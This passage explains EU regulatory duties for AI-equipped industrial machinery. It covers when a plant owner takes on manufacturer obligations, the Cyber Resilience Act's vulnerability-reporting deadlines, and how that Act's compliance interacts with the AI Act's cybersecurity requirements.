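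These requirements fit a compressor or centrifuge with a built-in AI controller better than they fit an optimiser that supervises a whole plant. A plant owner should still check them before adding AI to an existing machine. If the addition creates a hazard the manufacturer did not foresee and calls for certain new protective measures, the owner may take on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

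Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, sell products free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, and deal with new vulnerabilities throughout a support period. They already have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act's other requirements begin.

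A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. An optimiser that a plant writes for its own use would generally fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because nobody places it on the market. The plant would then have no vendor legally required to supply security updates, and would have to find and repair flaws itself.
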